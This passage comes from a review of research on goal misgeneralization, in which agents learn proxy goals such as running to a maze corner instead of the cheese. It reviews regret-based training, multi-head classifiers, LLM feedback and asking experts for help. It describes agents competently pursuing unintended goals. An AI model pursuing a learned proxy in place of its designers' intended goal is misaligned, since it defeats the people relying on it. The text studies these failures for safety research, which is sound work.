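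Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy is possible, while Theorem 2 rules one out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that for Theorem 1 they do not model which of the acceptable policies training will find. They also prove a converse to Theorem 2, that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum. So anyone who wants protection against every possible change in the levels has to find such a policy, whatever training method they use.

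The statement of Theorem 2 mentions a proxy, but no step of the proof depends on what the proxy is. The guarantee therefore holds for the corner, for the dish, and even for proxies that nobody has identified, provided that the levels that distinguish the proxy are among those the adversary can choose.

That proviso is a major limitation. In the maze with cheese in the corner, a level consists of the walls, the mouse's starting place and the position of the cheese, so no level contains a dish. Theorem 2 doesn't rule out a mouse that would follow a dish if it met one, because the adversary can't choose a level that would reveal this. The theorem restricts what the agent has learned to pursue only by limiting how badly it can behave within the space of levels.

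The guarantee also weakens under more realistic conditions. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within 0.1 of the worst, the largest shortfall the guarantee allows grows by 0.1. Or suppose two levels look identical to the agent but call for opposite moves, so no policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.3. Training then doesn't reward lowering regret below 0.3 on other levels, and in a deployment where zero regret was achievable, the largest shortfall allowed rises from 0.02 to 0.32. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that refining the objective could address this second problem.

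### What the method assumes in place of the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't need to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to train in distinguishing levels once they find them, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

To support the assumption about training, they point to simulators and learned models of the world, which can generate a very wide range of situations. This is reasonable for robots and games, but the range may still be incomplete. Designers who have not thought of a proxy cannot easily check whether their simulator contains the situations that would expose it.

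The assumption about reward is harmless in a maze, where touching the cheese is worth 1 wherever the cheese is. Elsewhere it may be the more doubtful of the two assumptions. Designers usually write a reward with ordinary situations in mind, and an adversary that looks for high regret will put the agent in unusual ones. The adversary could even concentrate training on errors in the reward, because if an error makes an enormous score possible in some level, every agent that sensibly ignores the error has high measured regret there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

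They also hope that the method will improve as AI systems do, since a more capable system would make a better adversary. Such an adversary might well find rare levels faster, but it would still be limited to the levels it can generate and the reward it has. If that reward is faulty, the adversary would probably find the faults faster too.

### Three mazes and three training methods

The experiments use 13-by-13 grids in which each free cell becomes a wall with 25% probability. The mouse can take at most 128 steps. Langosco and colleagues had built similar mazes, but with no distinguishing levels in training.

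| Maze | Proxy | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first doesn't get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, only chests earn a reward, and each chest uses up a key. A mouse that has learned to gather every key does well when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

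The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and added runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels. They scored every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. They report the average over several random seeds at the end of training, rather than the best run.

The experiments compared three training methods. Domain randomization, the usual approach, draws a fresh batch of levels from the training distribution for each update. It represents training to maximize average return. The other two methods are practical approximations to minimax expected regret.

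Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each one, and keeps those with the highest estimates. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates the estimates as the agent learns. PLR can replay the useful levels it samples any number of times, but it can't create them.

ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) does the same and also makes altered copies of stored levels. It applies 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting place, and keeps the copy if the agent's regret there is high. A single distinguishing level can therefore lead to many others.

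Both PLR and ACCEL need a value for regret, which the researchers calculated in two ways. The estimated version takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. The exact version uses an algorithm to solve the level and find the best possible return. In the cheese mazes, the algorithm finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the objects.

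### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

With domain randomization, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. Below those shares, the mice scored badly on the test levels. The researchers checked that this was goal misgeneralization and not a loss of skill. The same mice did well in ordinary levels, and in the test levels they still reached the corner or the dish efficiently.

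The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer such levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations of method and regret figure generalized correctly at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact regret did best, generalizing correctly in all three mazes at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Under the published settings, agents in the cheese mazes trained for 200 million steps in stretches of 128 steps, enough for roughly 1.6 million levels. At a share of one in 100,000, only about 16 of those levels would be distinguishing. Domain randomization would show the agent each of these once, whereas ACCEL can keep such a level and generate more like it.

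Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. The researchers ran it in Cheese on a Dish for up to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, even the full run did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Those methods take about twice as long for the same number of steps, because they also try out levels to estimate regret, but domain randomization fell short with 7.5 times as many steps.

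For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one mouse from each training set-up, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed while moving the cheese to each of 122 cells in turn. Mice trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more cells, but some still had "blind spots" where they failed to collect it. An average over random levels can hide such failures, and the goal "go to the corner" does not obviously explain them.

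### When estimated regret fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate relies on the best return the agent has achieved in the level so far. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, all within reach, but the agent has always gone around collecting keys and never opened more than one chest. The estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so the agent's estimated regret is close to zero even though it could have opened two more, and the adversary drops the level. With this estimate, the adversary no longer chose distinguishing levels more often than chance. ACCEL's extra freedom to edit levels seems to have made the problem worse, since a biased estimate could mislead it more than it could mislead PLR.

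This failure matters for unanticipated proxies. Estimated regret works well when an agent with the wrong goal sometimes succeeds by accident. A mouse heading for the corner sometimes runs into the cheese, and that one success shows what was possible. If success takes several deliberate steps, such accidents are rare, and the estimate may never show that anything is wrong. The method can therefore find one proxy much more easily than another that is equally harmful. If it works against the corner proxy, that gives little reason to expect it to work against a proxy that is harder to find.

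Exact regret solves the problem in these mazes, but it is seldom available elsewhere. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use rough estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the existing ones in their experiments. They want to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels, so the new estimate has yet to be shown to prevent ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests.

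Another recent approach replaces regret with "learnability", favouring levels that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. *Dreaming in Code* uses this score to choose its levels. Learnability could be a poor choice for goal misgeneralization. If a mouse runs to the corner and never reaches cheese lying elsewhere, levels with the cheese elsewhere would score low, even though the mouse needs to train on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose.

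### When training contains no distinguishing levels

An unanticipated proxy is most like the case where the share of distinguishing levels is zero. Theorem 2 still applies there because its adversary can choose any level in the space, but a practical adversary can only use levels it has found. PLR can only replay levels that the training distribution produces, so at a share of zero it fails, as domain randomization does.

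Whether ACCEL also fails depends on which edits it can make. In the main experiments, the researchers restricted the edits so that none could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. For example, an edit could move walls or the mouse, but not the cheese. With no distinguishing level to start from, this version of ACCEL could not produce more of them by editing.

The researchers then tried other editing rules. One variant ended each series of edits by placing the cheese at random, but only as often as in the training distribution. It performed worse than the main version because copies of distinguishing levels usually became ordinary again. A variant with unrestricted edits placed the cheese at random every time. With either regret figure, it filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none. The researchers conclude that ACCEL can prevent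 goal misgeneralization in this case if its edits can introduce such levels.

This result is encouraging, but we still have to ask what the edit rule presupposes, because someone decided that an edit could move the cheese. The rule helped even more in Keys and Chests, where the unrestricted edit produced one of exactly two equally likely mixtures: 3 keys with 10 chests, or 10 keys with 3 chests. The second is the mixture used in the test.

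In a maze with a handful of parameters, designers can easily write a rule that changes every parameter at random, without suspecting that any of them will cause a problem. But designers also choose the parameters. If they have not thought of the dish, they will not include a parameter for it, and no sequence of edits will produce a dish.

### Where the designers' knowledge entered

As Abdel Sadek and colleagues say, the training objective does not refer to the proxy, but their experiments depend on the proxy at several points.

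Knowledge of the intended goal enters first through the level generators. For each maze, the researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels, and mixed the two in a chosen proportion. The rare distinguishing levels in training therefore came from the same generator as the test levels, so the adversary only had to find more of what the test would contain. In a follow-up experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only in a small square around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Domain randomization scored badly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels and in some cases prevented the failure. This is better evidence that a mouse can learn to follow the cheese from a narrow set of examples, although the corner is still the only proxy tested.

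The edit rules also depended on the proxy, though in the main experiments this made the task harder for ACCEL. The researchers had to know which edits would create distinguishing levels in order to prevent them. Their knowledge helped the method only in the unrestricted variant.

Computing exact regret requires finding the best possible return in every level, which means knowing the intended goal there and how to achieve it, but nothing about the proxy. Where that is possible, there is less need to train an agent, since the algorithm that solves the level has already found the right path. The researchers present exact regret as a stand-in for better estimates than current methods can provide, so its results are best read as an indication of what the adversary could do with such estimates.

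In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, or channels, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese has one channel, but the dish has six identical ones, a more unusual choice that the researchers made to encourage the mouse to follow the dish and so produce a clearer failure. When they gave the dish a single channel, every method, including domain randomization, was somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. The extra channels made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods' results.

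Strengthening a proxy in order to study it is legitimate, but the size of the improvement in this maze depends partly on the designers' choice of the number six. With a different number, domain randomization might have needed less than 1%, or more. When a proxy is unanticipated, nobody will have adjusted how easy it is to learn so that the failure shows up clearly.

PLR with estimated regret in Cheese in the Corner depends least on any of this. It used no exact solutions or edits, and it succeeded at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed. The adversary was given no information about the corner, so the same procedure should work against another proxy if the training distribution already contains some levels that distinguish it, the reward is right in those levels, and the regret estimate reflects the agent's failure there. Those conditions may hold for many proxies that nobody has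 named. The experiments cannot show how many, since each tests one proxy the researchers chose.

### Measuring preferences over a grid of objects

Brown and Young measured what agents preferred across a large set of possible goals, rather than choosing a proxy and testing whether agents followed it. Their study is about predicting how goals generalize and does not propose a mitigation, but it shows how much a test of one proxy leaves out.

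Each agent learned to find one object placed at random in mazes of 8 by 8 cells. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then copied each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. Further runs included a distractor, an object that gave no reward when reached, and brought the total to 298.

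The tests added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Brown and Young placed each agent in 100 mazes for every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

They held out a quarter of the pairs and predicted the agents' choices in them by scoring the objects as the Elo system scores chess players, where the difference between two scores predicts who will win. These predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never seen.

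This is some evidence that tests can be informative about situations outside them. But each object appeared in 23 pairs, so the researchers had usually fitted its score on about 17 pairs besides the held-out one. The result shows that an agent's choice between a green ring and a black plus is predictable from its other choices involving those two objects, not that anyone could predict its response to an untested object such as a purple star.

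The agents' preferences also varied with the object they were trained on. On average, shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. But an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues' agents had mostly followed colour in a maze that made them choose between colour and shape. An experimenter who concluded from that maze that agents follow colour, and tested a mitigation only against that preference, could easily have missed what most of Brown and Young's agents had learned.

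Earlier training also affected what the agent preferred. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Someone who looked only at that last stage would have had no reason to test for blue. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value the new feature less. An agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

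Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history. Their model, which they call latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. It then simulates training as a gradual rise in the value of whatever the agent is rewarded for, with some of the rise spreading to other features. A fitted table describes how strongly each feature responds and how much it spills over. If an agent starts without preferences, the formula gives another object φ′ the following value after training on a goal φ:

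$$v(\phi') \propto \phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi.$$

Here φ and φ′ list the features of the two objects, and the matrix $SS^T$ records how similarly the network treats each pair of features. With the published values, after training on red crosses, a green cross has about 67% of the value of a red cross, and a red ring has about 25%. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose the green cross over the red ring.

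The model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted the favoured object in about 88% of pairs when Brown and Young scored it on all outcomes, and in 79% when they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only on agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than a uniform guess. Before building a benchmark, designers could use such forecasts to choose which proxies to test for, including some they would not otherwise have anticipated.

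It can only do this for features that someone has listed. Brown and Young chose four colours and six shapes, and every object filled a single cell of 16 by 16 pixels, so the 276 comparisons could not show whether an agent had learned to prefer small objects to large ones. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. They used one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for using one seed, but the results for any one agent are less certain because a different seed can reverse its preference between colour and shape.

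## Fixes that draw on outside information: several hypotheses, a language model's feedback, asking for help

Minimax regret depends on a generator that can produce levels that distinguish between possible goals, and on a reward that is correct in those levels. Other mitigations rely on a helper to provide information missing from the training data. A person chooses between candidate goals, a language model judges the agent's behaviour, or an expert takes over when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

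In principle, the helper only has to recognize success and doesn't need to know about the proxy. In most published experiments, however, researchers who already knew the proxy decided what the helper would see.

### Faces with words written on them

In 2022, Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, a set of images of smiling or unsmiling faces, each with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by reading the faces or the words. Either could be the mistake, since the designers might have wanted a program that extracts text. Aligned AI therefore asks for an algorithm that learns both classifiers, so that a person can say which one was intended.

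The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, and the share of these in which the word and the face conflict is called the mix rate. The two features are harder to separate at a low mix rate, because the algorithm sees few images in which they conflict. Aligned AI scores the two classifiers on a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression, and holds back a similar test set.

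An algorithm can score 0.75 by mostly random behaviour, so only performance above that level counts. For example, if both classifiers label images by the word, one is right on every validation image and the other on half, so their average is 0.75. Aligned AI's best reported result was 0.925, at a mix rate of 10%. The best score averaged over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903.

These are good scores for a difficult task, and the algorithm had no labels showing which unlabelled images contained a conflict. But the scorer had labels for both the word and the expression, and the entrants knew there were exactly two features to find. They also had access to the validation set, so anyone who used it for model selection would be choosing settings using labels for both features.

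Commenters on the announcement debated what entrants may know. One, who was planning a contest, asked how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier would see only the face and the other only the word. The reply was that cropping would be cheating because it relies on the entrant's own knowledge of the features. Another commenter agreed that it would be cheating in a benchmark of general ability, but said that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include as much knowledge of the problem as possible. Safety engineers are expected to use such knowledge.

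Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the domain. It meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool those engineers would use while monitoring a deployed system. The tool would automatically detect when features that had occurred together unexpectedly stopped doing so, and correct for it. The commenter accepted this description.

Both sides have a point, because they want the score to measure different things. Cropping might produce an excellent classifier for faces with words on them, which would be useful to a customer who needs one. But its success would not show whether the method can find a split that its designers did not expect, which the monitoring tool would have to do. A rule against cropping removes the most obvious use of the designers' knowledge, but entrants can still tune a method in subtler ways to suit images with exactly one word and one face.

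### How DivDis learns several answers

Aligned AI compared its own algorithms with DivDis, a method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). DivDis trains one neural network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must give the right answers on the labelled data, but training also pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled data. A person or a small set of labels then determines which head to keep.

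For heads $f_1, \ldots, f_N$, the training minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term penalizes errors on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much about one head's prediction can be inferred from the other's. The third discourages a head from making the same prediction for every input. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the last two terms.

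Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between heads instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree with it everywhere while relying on the same feature. Two such heads have high mutual information, so the training discourages this pairing.

This choice also relies on the word and the expression being roughly independent in the new data. If they agree in 90% of the unlabelled images, correct classifiers for the two features are far from independent, so the second term penalizes the pair that the designers want. Aligned AI found that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, where the features are independent.

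To choose a head, DivDis obtains labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, then keeps the head that got the most right. By default, it uses two heads and 16 labels.

Lee and colleagues tested this on an altered version of Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird images in which the background is a shortcut. They removed every training image of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while two independently trained networks with the same selection step reached 36.0%. The improvement therefore depended on training the heads to differ, because without that training there was no good classifier to select.

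The unlabelled images came from the benchmark's original validation set, where birds and backgrounds did not always match. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the network images in which the shortcut failed, although they did not have to specify that the background was the shortcut. They also found that, on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, DivDis relied much less than earlier methods on group labels for model selection.

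Their test on Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images, depends less on a known proxy. The new images came from a hospital that was absent from the labelled data, and nobody had planted a shortcut. DivDis scored 90.4%, while the best other method that used unlabelled images scored 86.7%. This is modest evidence that the approach can help with differences that nobody has identified. But the score does not show which features changed between hospitals or which ones the network stopped using, so it is hard to say which other differences the result would carry over to.

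### If a third feature also agrees with the labels

Suppose that in the labelled HappyFaces images, every smiling person was also photographed outdoors, and nobody noticed. As with the cheese, the corner and the dish, we could then infer from a high score whether the model relies on the setting only if the other images include smiling people indoors or unsmiling people outdoors.

If smiling people are outdoors in the unlabelled and validation images too, one head can read the word while the other detects outdoor scenes. Both classifiers get a perfect score. If a person labels an indoor photograph of an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as "sad", that label favours the outdoor detector as much as it would favour a real expression classifier. Lee and colleagues' formal description of their method has the same limitation, because it treats two classifiers as equivalent whenever they give the same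 answer on every unlabelled example.

If the setting varies independently in the new images, the benchmark can reveal the problem. A network with two heads might learn the word and the setting, but not the expression. On the balanced validation set, the classifier meant to detect expressions would be right about half the time, and the combined score would fall to about 0.75. The drop would expose a feature that nobody had named, but only because the validation set has labels for expression.

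Outside a benchmark, the only such labels are the few that a person supplies. If the two heads give opposite answers on 16 images, exactly one head is right on each image, so one of them must get at least 8 right. If neither head classifies by expression, the result might be 9 to 7, and the published selection rule would return the head with 9. A careful person would see that 9 out of 16 is close to chance and conclude that the right classifier was not among the candidates.

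More heads would help with a feature that varies. A commenter on the HappyFaces announcement suggested that preparing for every possible split would require more than two classifiers. Lee and colleagues used 20 heads on a simple problem with points in a plane and found that together the heads covered the range of straight-line boundaries consistent with the labels. Photographs contain far more possible features than points in a plane, and no number of heads will help if the setting and the expression always vary together.

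Monitoring a deployed system has an advantage that HappyFaces does not measure. The unlabelled images would come from actual use, so they would contain whatever new combinations of features had arisen there, including ones no designer would have thought to build. Still, a benchmark with two announced features is a weak test of whether an algorithm would pick out the right feature from all the others.

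EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), a contest on the same problem, mentions a case where the extra feature arose by accident. Classifiers trained to recognize a collapsed lung learned to look for the chest drain used to treat it, which makes them useless for patients who have not yet been treated. But the contest's own data followed the HappyFaces pattern. According to EffiSciences, its labelled images showed old and young faces with the matching word, "old" or "young", written on them.

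### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea of several hypotheses to an agent. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learns from ordinary CoinRun levels which images go with a reward. In the 50 levels where the coin has been moved, the agent heads mainly to the right and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

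Without help, the agent can pursue the average of the two candidate rewards, which Armstrong and colleagues call the prudent version. Alternatively, a person can look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right candidate. The agent then trains on that reward for another 100,000 steps, on levels where the coin has been moved.

| Agent | Information from levels with a moved coin | Test levels in which it got the coin |
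|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent beats random rightward moves by 16.20 points, more than four times the standard agent's margin. It also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, which suggests that it had learned to pursue the coin.

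It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on levels like these, so it is unclear how many misses came from a lack of skill and how many from the wrong goal. They describe goal misgeneralization as solvable based on this result. That is premature for one game with one known proxy, though they also call the result just a first step.

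The human choice supplies only one bit of information, which was enough because ACE had already narrowed the possibilities to two. ACE could do that because the 50 levels separated the coin from the right-hand end. ACE is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily check which assumptions are built into it about the features it is meant to find.

### A language model as supervisor

A language model could replace the person, and it might also point out problems the designers had missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). They used the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region around that corner where the cheese could be placed.

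1. They trained the agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then paused and recorded 300 of its attempts.
2. They gave GPT-4 examples of the mazes and paths as text, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings.
3. Following one of its suggestions, they ran the agent in new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 attempts.
4. They formed 1,800 pairs from these attempts, and GPT-4 said which attempt in each pair it preferred.
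5. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts GPT-4's preferences, and used it as the reward for the last 25 million steps, back in the original mazes.

GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever attempt came second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

The method improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It did about as well as the ordinary reward for the other three, including size 1, where the intended goal and the proxy are indistinguishable in the training mazes.

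The prompts stated the intended goal. In the first, the researchers explained that the mouse "needs to learn to get the cheese", and when they asked for preferences, they reminded GPT-4 twice that this was the goal. The text version of each maze also marked the cheese as the goal. GPT-4 only had to judge which attempt came closer to what the designers wanted, without having to work out what that was. When asked whether a path reached the cheese, it was right only 77% of the time on a set where half the paths did. A current model would presumably do better, but someone would still have to tell it the goal.

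GPT-4 identified the problem with the cheese's location in 80% of queries, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This bears on whether a language model can point out problems that designers don't suspect. However, the failure had been public since at least 2022, so GPT-4's training data may have included it. GPT-4 also gave several suggestions. One published answer lists eight, including mazes with moving walls, new starting points and "fake cheeses" that might distract the mouse.

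Nait El Barj and Sautory followed up only the suggestion about location. They already knew that location was the problem, and their test would measure it. Anyone without that knowledge would have had to test all eight suggestions or guess. In a better experiment, the researchers would have built mazes from every suggestion and then tested the agent against a proxy they had not chosen in advance.

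They also say that the agent never saw the test environment during training, but the reward model was in effect trained on it, because that model learned from attempts in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, as in the test.

### An agent that asks for help

Asking for help is an attractive response to unanticipated proxies because an expert who can take over during use does not have to predict how the agent will fail. But the agent has to ask at the right time, which requires some way to recognize an unfamiliar situation, and it may be entirely confident as it runs past the coin.

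In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert agent with the coin at random positions. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

Some of Trinh and colleagues' detectors used the agent's uncertainty, for instance by asking for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Others used Deep SVDD, which learns to enclose familiar observations in a small sphere and treats anything far from the centre as unusual. The researchers applied it both to the raw images and to the agent's internal representation of them.

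They took the thresholds from percentiles of the scores in ordinary training levels, so the detectors used no information about the test levels. They reported how often the agent got the coin at each rate of asking, so they didn't have to choose one threshold or decide how much the expert's time was worth.

Every method did better than the agent on its own, but the detectors based on uncertainty triggered requests for help most often at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Deep SVDD did somewhat better, but requesting help at random moments worked about as well as its best version and clearly better than the detectors based on uncertainty. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having an expert who knew about moved coins, and little or none from the timing of the requests.

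To find out how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels themselves. The one given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both performed far better than the other methods, but training them required levels that designers would not have if they had not anticipated the proxy.

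Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. During training, the agent could collect every reward by running right, so it had no need to represent the coin separately. This is a serious problem for any detector that relies on the agent's internal representation, because the better an agent can do by following a proxy, the less training pushes it to represent what the designers care about.

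The experiment is a fairer test than most of those above because the detectors had no information about the proxy. They largely failed even though the proxy was so simple, which is a reason to doubt that they would notice subtler ones.

### Deciding when to ask without test data

A larger benchmark followed a few months later. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks with a simulated robot arm. This time asking had a price. On each step where the expert acts, the agent receives

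$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step in the test tasks and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1, an agent that always leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of values of α.

They also proposed a way of choosing settings without running the test. They simulate the test on the ordinary training tasks, using a weakened version of the agent as the one that needs help and the fully trained agent as the expert. They then use the threshold that works best in this simulation for the real test. Methods that used the simulation came first in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing settings under the true test conditions instead usually made little difference, although CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in the simulation, again performed surprisingly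 well. No method came first in more than three environments.

The rehearsal still requires knowing how well the unaided agent scores on the test on average. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal and reasonable assumption, and they left out environments where they could not make the weakened agent match that score closely enough. But it is a strong assumption when the proxy is unanticipated, because designers who knew that their agent scored badly in new situations would already know that something was wrong.

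The weakened agent is also a poor stand-in for one with the wrong goal. It is less skilled because it has had less training, and its mistakes may well come with signs of uncertainty. An agent that has learned to run right is skilled and may show no such signs. The benchmark's test conditions also focus on skill. In its version of CoinRun, the levels change from easy to hard, but the coin does not move to a random position. A good score there is evidence that an agent can recognize when a task is too hard for it, which is useful but is not evidence about goal misgeneralization.

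Asking for help also has theoretical support. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can learn safely in an environment where some mistakes are permanent if it can ask a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. Its total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so its average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks shrink towards zero.

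The guarantee depends on which states count as similar, though not on a list of proxies. If the agent compared states using a representation like that of Trinh and colleagues' agent, a level with the coin on the left might look much like one with the coin on the right, and the agent could wrongly apply what it learned in one to the other without asking for help.

Experts can also be wrong. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* used experts trained on the test tasks or programmed to solve them, and Trinh and colleagues had used similar experts. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) examines what happens when a program learning to control a machine can consult an existing controller that is competent but imperfect. It notes that researchers had proposed each such method on a different benchmark and had not tested imperfect experts. When it compared the methods under common conditions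 and deliberately degraded the expert, the performance of some methods collapsed, and others did worse than learning without an expert, even though the expert was fairly good.

Those experiments concern skill at control, but the difficulty applies to goals too. In CoinRun, the expert could correct the agent only because the expert's training had included levels where the coin was moved. An expert trained on the same levels as the agent would have advised it to keep running right.

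## Image classification: what happens when a second shortcut is left unlabelled

In mazes and CoinRun, researchers usually tested a mitigation against the one proxy they had built the levels around. Image classification allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can put two misleading cues in the same pictures, label only one for the mitigation, and check how much the classifier relies on the other.

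These systems are classifiers, which take an image and return a label rather than pursue goals. A classifier can still rely on a shortcut, or spurious feature, which is an input feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. The experiments can show whether reducing reliance on one shortcut also reduces reliance on another, but not whether an agent would competently pursue a wrong goal through a long task. Classifiers also start with an advantage, because most of the datasets below include some training images in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer, whereas CoinRun's original levels contained no such exceptions.

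### Accuracy in the worst group

Waterbirds, the collection on which Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, asks a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, the background usually matches the bird. A group label records both the type of bird and the background, which makes four groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report these accuracies for ordinary training:

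| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 96.3% | 72.6% |
| Landbird | 73.3% | 99.3% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 97.3%, which hides the problem because mismatched pictures are rare. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group g:

$$\min_{g} P(f(x) = y \mid g),$$

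where f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x and y is the right answer. Here it is 72.6%.

Computing this number requires first deciding what the groups are. Suppose the classifier also relies on a photographer's logo, which misleads it in one in twenty pictures in each group. Each group's accuracy then falls by at most five points, and the table doesn't show that the logo caused the loss.

### Labels that return through model selection

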